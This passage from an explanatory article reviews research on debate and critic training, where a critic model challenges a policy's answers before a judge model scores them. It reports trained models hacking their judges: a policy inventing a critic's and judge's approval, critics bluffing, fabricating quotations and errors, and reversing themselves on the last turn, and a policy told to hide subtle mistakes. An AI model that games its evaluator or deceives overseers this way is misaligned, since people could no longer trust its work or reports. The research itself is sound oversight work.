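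In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order to the top of a pile through the day, and a secretary always types the top letter. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The policy's solution assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so it counted only the ways in which some of letters 1 to 7 could remain, which gave 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 could also arrive later in the afternoon or have been typed before lunch. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 has k + 1 possible places in the order, or is already typed. Adding up these cases gives 704.

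After its solution, the policy wrote remarks that it attributed to Bob, who finds no flaws, and to the judge, who finds the reasoning correct. No critic had taken part. The policy also called the problem an "easy win" and wrote several times about being rewarded. The real judge restated the argument, at one point putting letter 9 last instead of first, and accepted the answer. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

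With a critic, the policy didn't develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which persuaded the judge. The critic also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem had to be real. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

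In one transcript, the policy derived a lower limit for a quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic objected that, at that limit, the cubic equation has only one real root, while the solution needs three. The judge confirmed this and rejected the answer. In another transcript, the critic claimed that a correct solution was contradictory in a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often each outcome occurred.

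The critic's reward mattered more than its instructions. The default instructions were to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by late training, presumably because it usually loses the verdict when it concedes. Instructions to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

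A judge that can solve the problems itself has less need of a debate. To test one that can't, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge lost reliability fastest on its own, more slowly with a critic, and slowest with a critic and a rebuttal. The policy's accuracy was lowest with the judge alone and highest with the rebuttal, where it nearly matched the accuracy reached with the normal judge and a critic. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

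In the runs with a rebuttal, the weak judge started with a lower MCC than the normal judge with a critic, but the two fell at about the same rate. The team suggests that how fast a judge gets worse may matter more for accuracy than how good it is at the start. This is plausible because a mediocre judge still gives right answers more reward on average, as long as the policy hasn't discovered where the judge makes mistakes.

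The debates became worse. The critic relied on bluffs, invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the policy of misreading the problem, often in bold or capital letters. The policy also used capitals and accusations in its rebuttals. The critic could easily sway the judge when it saw only the solution and the critique, but the judge focused more on the mathematics when it also saw a rebuttal. In one exchange, the critic vaguely questioned a derivative without naming an error, the policy explained why the derivative was correct, and the judge accepted the solution. Some of the benefit may come from letting the policy expose a bluff, which matters more when the judge can't spot it alone.

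### Players with instructions to mislead

The team also tested whether debate rewards could overcome bad instructions by telling the policy to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it complied, though not always well. In some solutions it jumped to an answer that its own work didn't support, and in one it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

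Training removed this behaviour, with or without a critic, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. Accuracy started much lower than in the runs with ordinary instructions but reached about the same peak. The critic again kept the normal judge reliable for longer. With the weakened judge and no critic, the policy took about 20% of the run to unlearn its instructions and then began to hack the judge as before.

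In a further run with the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to mislead, by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. It learned to invent arithmetic errors, and training never corrected this. The judge became less reliable, but the policy's peak accuracy was about the same as without the critic's misleading instructions. The asymmetry between the policy and the critic makes sense because the policy's instructions worked against its reward, while the critic's reward also encourages attacking right solutions.

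Instructing a policy in its prompt to give wrong answers is a mild form of misalignment. The instruction doesn't make the policy persist with wrong answers once they are no longer rewarded, and training can remove the behaviour because every wrong answer risks a lower reward. If a model had instead learned to behave well during training and badly elsewhere, the judge would have nothing to penalise. Kenton and colleagues leave learned misbehaviour to future work.

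### The critic can hack the judge too

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's responses became much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The policy's accuracy then collapsed. Because the critic gains exactly what the policy loses, it earns as much by discrediting a right answer as by exposing a wrong one. If it wins nearly every time, right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, so the policy has little to learn from. Any remaining differences in reward may depend on which solutions happen to withstand the critic's tricks.

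The successful runs therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic in proportion to any excess. The limit applied only to what the judge could read, so the critic could still reason privately at length. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the policy's accuracy stayed stable. The team did not report a longer limit that worked.

Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking of the judge unless developers restrict the players. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the policy has to prepare for every possible attack. A word limit reduces this advantage but may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Their result contrasts with concurrent work in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic increasingly won with spurious critiques.

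The critic may be able to recognise good solutions even though it uses tricks. In a separate test, the team froze the policy and used the answer key to reward the critic for saying correctly whether each solution was right. The critic learned this reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Its arguments may have changed the judge's verdict too rarely, or the verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from. Either way, a critic that can tell whether a solution is right can still struggle to persuade the judge, which limits how much a better critic can help.

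### Does the critic have to train?

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a judge with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the policy. But the research group Arcadia Alignment found in a 2026 experiment that an untrained critic provided almost all of the benefit.

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n as a cheap stand-in for debate training. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge scored every combination. To imitate an optimized policy, they calculated how often each solution would win if the policy drew n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom of 50, this probability is

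(k ÷ 50)ⁿ − ((k − 1) ÷ 50)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above this solution, and the second is the chance that they all rank below it. The top solution's chance of being selected rises from 2% with one draw to 18% with ten. Optimizing the critic works the same way but favours critiques that lower the judge's score. The policy then chooses among solutions by their scores after criticism.

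An invented example shows why adding a critic can matter more than optimizing it:

| Solution | Judge's score without a critique | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 | Average after criticism | Lowest after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The wrong solution wins without a critic, but adding one makes the right solution win, whether the policy uses the average critique or the most damaging one. The right solution wins by a larger margin with the most damaging critique.

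The experiment used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs written in the formal language Lean). The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning switched off. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered with a single word, and the score was the probability it gave to "yes". Most of the analysis used questions that the debater usually got wrong, but 30 randomly chosen questions gave similar results.

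On LiveCodeBench, optimizing the policy against the judge alone raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. On the puzzles, the same optimization raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so optimizing against the judge didn't always lead to hacking. Adding an unoptimized critic reduced over-fitting to the judge on the programming and Lean questions. Optimizing the critic as well did not measurably change accuracy in any of the three sets.

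A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles, but on Lean it lowered accuracy while the policy won more often. The team also tried replacing the debate with extra thinking, matched in length to the longest critique and rebuttal. The policy gained more from this than from debate on Lean, but less on the other two sets. A long chain of thought may be more useful for writing a formal proof than comments from a critic that can't run the proof checker.

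The null result for optimizing the critic isn't conclusive, because the test was too noisy to detect small gains and the critic mattered on some individual questions. In five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped by finding an input on which the program failed. In one of the others, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, and optimization made things worse. A follow-up analysis posted under the report attributes most of the benefit of extra critiques to averaging, which makes the score less noisy. Picking the most damaging critique helped little, except on the programming problems with a rebuttal.

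One of the successful critiques was wrong. The task was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two points attached, the program's formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and found no error, and the judge scored the program at 0.59. A strong critique gave 4, and the score dropped to 0. The true value is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first point, one step to return, and an average of three more to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the program, but it can't have checked the critique carefully. A critic with equally bad arithmetic could probably have persuaded it to reject a correct program.

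The two experiments disagree about untrained critics, possibly because one used best-of-n and the other used training. Best-of-n chooses among answers that the starting model already writes, one question at a time. Training can make a trick that worked on one problem common on all of them, as happened with the imitation of the judge. A fixed critic may therefore catch most of the starting model's errors but miss the ones that a policy learns to make after thousands of attempts against it. This explanation is a guess, since the frozen-critic runs were preliminary and the two teams used different models and tasks. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that training could select for such general tricks and that their method can't detect them.

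### When a critique helps the judge

A critic also has to be useful to the particular judge that reads it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a judge labels answers more accurately when it reads a critique. They did not train any model. In their version, the critic can agree with the answer or dispute it. They compared this with consultancy, where the model that wrote the answer also argues for it and no critic replies. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1.

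The experiments used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is correct 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
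|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. The checking figures cover only correct verdicts. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, so its exact size depends on the wording.

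For the three pairs that improved, the judges became better at recognising wrong answers, which is what training needs. Their false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed roughly the same. Macro-F1 alone would not show this, because it can also rise when a judge rejects more answers, right or wrong. With 60% of answers right, a judge that switched from accepting every answer to tossing a coin would gain about 12 points.

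Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was about as good as the judge at this. The debater was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

Second, the judge has to treat a criticism as a claim to check. The three judges that improved kept doing their own checking after a critic was added. The other two checked much less and summarised the critic's objection as if it were evidence. A critic may even put these two judges at risk, since a policy could learn to exploit whatever the critic overlooks and the judge would be less likely to notice.

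These conditions are tentative because the study had only five pairs. Each pair met both conditions or neither, so we can't tell from this study whether one would be enough. The pairs that improved were also the most capable. When debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A judge that mostly adopts a better critic's opinion becomes more accurate, but it also repeats the critic's mistakes.

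Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the pairs that improved, the judge reached the same verdict without them on 94% to 99% of answers. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit for their normal judge. A second consultant didn't help much on the programming problems either, so the benefit there came from independent criticism and not just from more text.

The weakened judge in the training experiment is harder to reconcile with the second condition, because the critic swayed it easily, yet adding the critic still slowed the judge's decline and improved the policy. Perhaps a critic can protect training without making each verdict much more reliable. When the judge works alone, one trick can succeed every time, so training makes that trick more common. Even a careless critic can make the trick's success less predictable and remove most of its advantage.

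### Tasks without checkable answers

All three studies used tasks with known answers. Arcadia Alignment argue that if debate training doesn't work on such tasks, it almost certainly won't work on vaguer ones. But success on tasks with known answers doesn't show that debate training will work on vaguer ones. Even programming is only partly checkable, since a program can pass its tests and still be impossible to maintain.

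Debate should plausibly carry over to some of these tasks, because a judge that may not be able to assess a whole research proposal can often assess a specific objection. Elasky and colleagues give the examples of a hidden confound in an experiment and an inconsistency between sections of a text. Such tasks could even be easier in one respect than the mathematics problems, where the judge had to rule on the final answer. After finding a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have had to solve the problem to see whether the answer was wrong. A judge reviewing an experiment can lower the score because of the confound itself.

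The argument against is that debate seems to work best when the judge can check what the critic says. The judge can test a program on an input or redo a step of algebra, but it has no similar procedure for the claim that an essay is shallow or a policy proposal unwise, so it may have to take the criticism on trust. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be much harder to detect on such tasks. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), research on overseeing stronger models generally assumes that a solution can come with some proof of its correctness, even if a person needs help to check it. It is unclear what would count as such a proof for an essay, so the theory has the same gap. In a long argument, a policy may also hide an error where neither side can easily find it.

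A judge may also reach the correct verdict and still be misled. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that true statements can mislead through selection and framing, and that a debate can reach the right verdict without controlling what else the judge takes from it. Users of a debate-trained policy never see the debate, but they read its first answers, which were trained to be as convincing as possible. This hardly matters for a competition problem, but medical or political advice could survive every factual objection and still mislead the reader.

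It would also be difficult to tell whether debate training had worked. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge in place of the answer key. But the policies that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained on essays and other open-ended requests fooled this kind of stronger judge, so a rising score from it wouldn't prove that the training had worked. The evidence so far supports using a critic where individual flaws are easy to verify, such as a contradiction between a summary and its source. There is very little evidence about tasks that depend mainly on taste or values.

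## What does a critic learn when it is paid to win?

A critic rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer learns to get answers rejected, whether or not they are wrong. A false criticism that persuades the judge earns the same reward as a true one, so training makes both more common. The policy can still improve while this happens, because it learns from which of its answers do better than the others, not from how many the judge accepts.

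### Why false objections pay

Suppose the policy correctly gives 41 for the picture problem, and the critic writes eight critiques of its solution. The judge gives eight verdicts on the solution for each critique. Seven critiques concede that the solution is right, the judge accepts it every time, and each of these critiques gets a reward of 0. The other critique falsely claims that Quincy drew 20 more pictures than Randy. The judge rejects the solution in two of the eight verdicts, so this critique gets 0.25. Under GRPO, its advantage is about +2.5, as large as if the judge had rejected the solution all eight times. Over many such groups, the critic would stop conceding that correct solutions are right.

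A wrong answer contains a real flaw, so the critic can be rewarded for a true criticism as well as a false one. If the solution is sound, the critic can be rewarded only for false or trivial objections. As the policy improves, more of the critic's training comes from sound solutions. In the debate runs of Kenton and colleagues, accuracy peaked at about 75%, so by then roughly three quarters of the solutions the critic attacked had the right final answer.

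Critics that haven't been trained this way tend to make the opposite mistake, endorsing wrong answers more often than they invent objections to right ones. Elasky and colleagues found this in all five pairs of models they tested, with between 7% and 20% of answers receiving an endorsement they didn't deserve. A developer who tests a critic before training may therefore see mostly missed flaws and not expect spurious critiques.

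### A judge that rejects more and more right answers

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a policy and critic that developed this problem, in concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own. Both were Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, and they debated the harder problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The judge was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters or, in other runs, the same Qwen3 model as the debaters. In the two-turn version, the policy proposes a solution and the critic responds. In the four-turn version, the policy then writes a rebuttal and the critic replies again, so the critic has the last word in both versions.

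For comparison, the team also trained the policy with the judge alone and with the answer key. Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate runs did better than training with the judge alone and worse than training with the answer key. With the stronger judge, all the runs performed similarly, probably because that judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

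But the Llama judge became much less reliable. In the four-turn run, its share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more right answers. The stronger judge drifted the same way, but more slowly and not as far. The researchers read the debates and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or below the standard of a proof. In four-turn debates, it would first agree that the solution looked correct, then declare it wrong in the final turn, when the policy could no longer reply.

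The team blames two features of the game. The critic is rewarded only for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, not for honesty, and it always speaks last. They expect similar behaviour from other models and on other tasks under the same rules. As possible fixes, they suggest penalising the critic heavily if the policy can identify a critique as spurious, and having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the game robust or just lead to subtler failures.

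Both fixes have weaknesses. Someone has to decide whether a critique is spurious, and if the same judge decides, the policy has an incentive to call every critique spurious. Simultaneous statements would prevent either side from speaking last but would still reward false objections. In the rebuttal runs of Kenton and colleagues, the critic kept bluffing even though the policy spoke last.

The rise in accuracy is preliminary evidence because it comes from a single random seed, the team had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the judge alone, and they didn't test a frozen critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting policy could already solve most of these problems, and think this led the team to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. If so, the policy may have had a lot of unused ability that even a poor reward could bring out.

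### How the policy can learn from such a judge

In these runs, the policy's update computed each debate's advantage by subtracting the average reward of a group of eight debates on the same problem from that debate's reward. If a harsher critic lowers every reward in the group by 0.2, the average also falls by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. The update depends on how much the rewards differ within the group, so a judge can reject most right answers and still train the policy to write them.

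Suppose four of eight answers are right and four are wrong. At first the judge accepts right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 30%. The critic then learns to write spurious critiques, and the judge's acceptance rates fall to 30% and 10%. The share of correct verdicts drops from 80% to 60%, but a right answer is still three times as likely to earn reward as a wrong one. It is plausible that the judge would still favor right answers, because the critic can use empty rhetoric against any answer but can also point to real flaws in the wrong ones.

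Rad and colleagues give a formula for how strongly GRPO favours right answers when each verdict is a yes or a no:

average advantage of right answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J ÷ σ

Here J is the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The table applies this to the example and to two worse cases. The last column shows how often all eight answers get the same verdict, assuming one independent verdict per answer.

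| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | J ÷ σ | Groups with identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns to persuade | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 1.22 | 0.5% |
| Critic often wins | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 16% |
| Critic nearly always wins | 3% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.14 | 85% |
| Critic hurts right answers more | 10% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.28 | 27% |

In the table's third row, the critic wins almost every time, as it did when Kenton and colleagues did preliminary runs without a word limit. The judge is still three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, but in 85% of groups it rejects every answer, so the policy learns nothing from those groups. Averaging eight independent verdicts per answer, as Kenton and colleagues did, would reduce that share to about 27%. Averaging real verdicts may help less, because errors within a group may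 not be independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that all answers in a group get zero advantage more often than they would if errors were independent.

In the table's last row, J is negative and training favours wrong answers. This could happen if the objection the critic uses most works best against correct solutions. For example, an objection that a solution is incomplete might count against a short, correct answer more than a long, wrong one.

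A positive J doesn't guarantee that the policy learns to answer correctly either, because J is based on averages. In the table's second row, the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Suppose it accepts one of the four wrong answers 40% of the time and never accepts the other three. J is still 0.20, but the answer most likely to earn reward is now a wrong one, so training would make that kind of wrong answer more common.

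### Catching flaws and inventing them

Before these debate experiments, OpenAI had studied the tension between finding real flaws and inventing false ones in critics that wrote for human readers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to comment on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They rated several critiques of the altered code, noting whether each caught the bug and whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks. A reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and CriticGPT was trained against it. The raters knew where at least one real bug was, so they could more easily recognise a critique that missed it.

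On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's equally often. OpenAI attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems, but CriticGPT still produced many more of both than human reviewers did.

A single critique could identify a real flaw and also include a trivial complaint. One program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT's critique correctly identified a security flaw, which was that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. It also listed as a problem that the program opened files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything else.

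Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. As an invented example, suppose each comment has a 30% chance of naming the bug and a 20% chance of making a false claim, independently of the others. Two comments catch the bug 51% of the time and include a false claim 36% of the time. With five comments, these figures rise to 83% and 67%.

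To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and picked the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of highlighted passages.

A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which found more real problems but also made more false claims. The four settings tested produced between two and five highlights on average. Without the search that used this bonus, reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT more cautious, and it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT was rewarded for a reader's approval and learned to say less, unlike the critic rewarded for verdicts, which learned to attack everything.

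McAleese and colleagues couldn't determine which balance is best for training a policy, because that would require a separate training run for each setting. They also ran CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers first rated "flawless". These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted false criticisms.

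In a test with known answers, however, critiques didn't significantly help contractors. The contractors saw two programs for a difficult competition problem, only one of which passed the problem's tests, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The critics often couldn't find the bugs in these programs, so readers' approval of critiques on ordinary code was weak evidence of how useful critiques would be on problems this hard.

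*Critique-RL* (2025) reports another version of the trade-off. Critics rewarded indirectly, based on the answers the policy wrote before and after a critique, became better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

OpenAI later adopted different standards for training and for human readers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer, says that checks used in training can be over-sensitive because catching mistakes matters more there than avoiding false alarms. Users ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so the released version reports fewer problems but is right more often. The ranking argument helps explain why over-sensitive checks may be tolerable in training, since false alarms do less damage if they affect good and bad programs equally.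 However, the paper warns that a policy trained too hard against such checks may become overly cautious or learn a particular style to satisfy them.

### Paying only for real flaws

A more direct remedy is to reward the critic only when the flaw it names is real. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with an outside validator, a program or other procedure that checks one specific claim. The critic names one likely flaw in an answer. If the validator confirms it, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. The critic gets no reward for persuasiveness, and any critique of a flawless answer earns 0, so the reward doesn't favor convincing false objections.

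In one experiment, the policy wrote short biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. The critic picked a sentence and stated the false claim in it. The validator first confirmed that the sentence really made that claim, since the critic could otherwise earn reward by inventing a falsehood and attributing it to the policy. It then checked the claim against Wikipedia. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies by a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters:

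| Training method | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Reward model alone | 21.0 | 10.0 | 0.677 |
| Validator checks every fact | 20.7 | 6.0 | 0.775 |
| Validator checks the trained critic's claims | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Validator checks a frozen critic's claims | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic, random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

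Training with the critic used 48,000 validator checks, compared with about 342,000 when the validator checked every fact. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, training with the critic raised the share correct from 0.653 to 0.889, compared with 0.867 for checking every fact. In the first rounds, the critic's accusations were often minor or wrong, and the share correct dipped slightly before it rose.

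The frozen critic seems to have done as well as the trained one, but mostly because its policy stated fewer facts. The policy also learned to evade the frozen critic. Late in training, about 81% of the claims that the frozen critic flagged were true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. So even the trained critic, which was rewarded only for finding real flaws, was wrong about most of the claims it flagged. These false flags did little harm because they didn't increase the critic's reward or reduce the policy's.

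In the programming experiment, the critic wrote a test input meant to break the policy's program. One program was supposed to resize a grid of filled and empty pixels and make only the new pixels empty, but it erased the existing ones too. Before training, the critic tested the program on an empty grid, where the bug makes no difference. After training, the critic's test enlarged a filled grid, which exposes the bug.

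The validator ran each test input on a reference program and on the policy's program and compared the outputs. Wu and colleagues trained with the critic on 2,000 problems, and the average score across several programming benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one starting model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. Training on about 22,000 problems with their existing tests gave averages of 52.3 and 55.9 and required running 7.86 million tests, compared with 192,000 when training with the critic.

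The share of tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with a frozen critic but stayed above 39% with a trained one. This supports the idea that a policy learns to make errors that a frozen critic misses. But the effect on the finished policy was small. On HumanEval, a standard benchmark, the policy scored 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems out of 164.

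The method depends heavily on a reliable validator. When the validator's verdicts on the biographies were random, training left the policy slightly less accurate than before. A reliable validator also needs a source of truth. For the programs, Wu and colleagues had a model write reference solutions and kept only those that passed the dataset's existing tests, so they already had much of what they would need to train the policy without a critic. For the biographies, the validator checked claims against Wikipedia. The same procedure also measured the final accuracy, so any errors it made consistently might not show up in the reported scores.

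Such a validator can also check only what the critic can state as a single checkable claim. It can catch a wrong date in a biography, but not an important omission or a misleading emphasis, and a policy can reduce its risk of being caught by saying less. For the research proposals and value judgements that layered judges are meant for, there may be no reference work to consult or test to run. A meta-judge would then have to do the checking, and it is another model that the critic can learn to persuade.

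## Does judging the critiques keep the critic honest?

Judging the critiques can stop a critic from inventing flaws, but it does much less to stop the critic from omitting real ones. If the critic doesn't mention a flaw, a meta-judge that only checks the critic's claims has no claim about that flaw to check. To penalise the omission, the meta-judge needs information about the flaw from another source, such as an expert's notes on the answer.

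### Is a critique easier to judge than an answer?

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Wen and colleagues propose that criticising a critique is likewise easier than criticising the answer, and that each further level is easier again. A critique of a long proof picks out the steps that matter, so the next reader can concentrate on those. If they are right, a person who can't assess an answer might still be able to assess a critique of a critique of it.

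The team tested this with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice exam questions. At the lowest level, participants answered a question themselves. At the next, they read two other people's worked answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the third level, they also read two such critiques before answering.

| Task | Answering | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques | Vote among people who judged answers |
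|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level, and on four of the five tasks people judged critiques faster than they judged answers. But people at the higher levels also had more of other people's work to draw on. To allow for this, the last column shows the accuracy of a majority vote among people who judged answers, with roughly the same total effort. Judging critiques beat the vote by 0 to 4 percentage points, and one question is worth 1.6 points. The team tried a third level of criticism on English reading and mathematics, where it added four and two correct answers out of 64, respectively.

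In a second experiment, the same participants judged the work of two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and English questions that the models answered better than the participants did. Participants who read a model's critiques did better than those who read only its answers in three of the four comparisons, one for each model and subject pair. But accuracy fell in three of the four when participants read the model's critiques of its own critiques. Their accuracy then ranged from 0.8 points below to 3.9 points above that of the model output they were judging.

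Models did worse when they handled every level themselves. Across five public datasets, their critiques and higher-order critiques mostly failed to beat their first answers. Results were better on questions that a model had answered correctly less than 70% of the time, but most of the gain came from the first critique. On competition mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 31.7% without criticism, 34.6% with one level, 35.2% with two and 35.9% with three. On questions about common misconceptions, it scored 25.7% without criticism, 39.6% with one level, 37.9% with two and 38.7% with three. Because the team selected questions with poor first answers, some of the initial gain may be regression to the mean.

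None of these experiments trained a model against the higher levels. The participants were trying to be right, and nobody gained by misleading the next reader. The task at each level was also to answer the exam question, not to judge whether a critique was honest. The results therefore give some support to the idea that critiques help people, but they provide little evidence about how a critic would behave if training rewarded it for satisfying a meta-judge.

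### Paying a verifier only for real flaws

DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its critic, the verifier, partly on judgments of its critiques. To stop the verifier from inventing flaws, Shao and colleagues multiplied its reward for matching the expert's score by the meta-verifier's grade for its list of flaws.

The grade is 0 if every listed flaw is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It is 1 if every listed flaw is real, unless the verifier expressed itself inaccurately or gave a score that doesn't fit the flaws it found. The table applies these rules to a proof that an expert scored 0, assuming the meta-verifier makes no mistakes and the format is correct.

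| What the verifier writes | Closeness to the expert's score | Meta-verifier's grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the fatal flaw, scores the proof 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the fatal flaw and an invented one, scores it 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented flaw, scores it 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names only a real but minor flaw, scores it 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports no flaws, scores it 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

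Without the meta-verifier, the first three analyses would all earn 1. Adding it rewards the verifier for finding the real flaw.

After training with the new reward, the average grade for the verifier's analyses of held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored the proofs as accurately as before. But those grades came from the meta-verifier, whose grades were also part of the training reward. A verifier that had learned to describe invented flaws convincingly would have produced the same rise. As with a single judge, a higher score from the judge used in training is not evidence of quality. Expert grades for the analyses before and after training would be much stronger evidence.

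A small test with known labels suggests that confirming flaws removes invented ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared four verification systems on 21 proofs. Three baseline systems repeatedly accepted some invalid proofs and reported nonexistent gaps in valid ones. The fourth checked each step and had to confirm a flaw before rejecting a proof. It caught all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones, stopping on the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. This system also checked the steps more strictly, so the improvement can't be attributed to the confirmation stage alone.

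Multiplying the rewards can also give the verifier a higher expected reward for accepting a proof it rates as probably wrong than for rejecting it. Suppose the verifier assigns a 70% chance that a proof is worthless and a 30% chance that it is perfect, but could name the real flaw in only 40% of the worthless cases. If only the score counts, the expected reward is 0.70 for rejecting the proof and 0.30 for accepting it. With the meta-verifier, the expected reward for rejecting falls to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, while accepting without comment stays at 0.30. The unchanged accuracy suggests that this effect was small or that other improvements offset it, but wrong acceptances could also have risen while wrong rejections fell.

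### Flaws that no verifier reports

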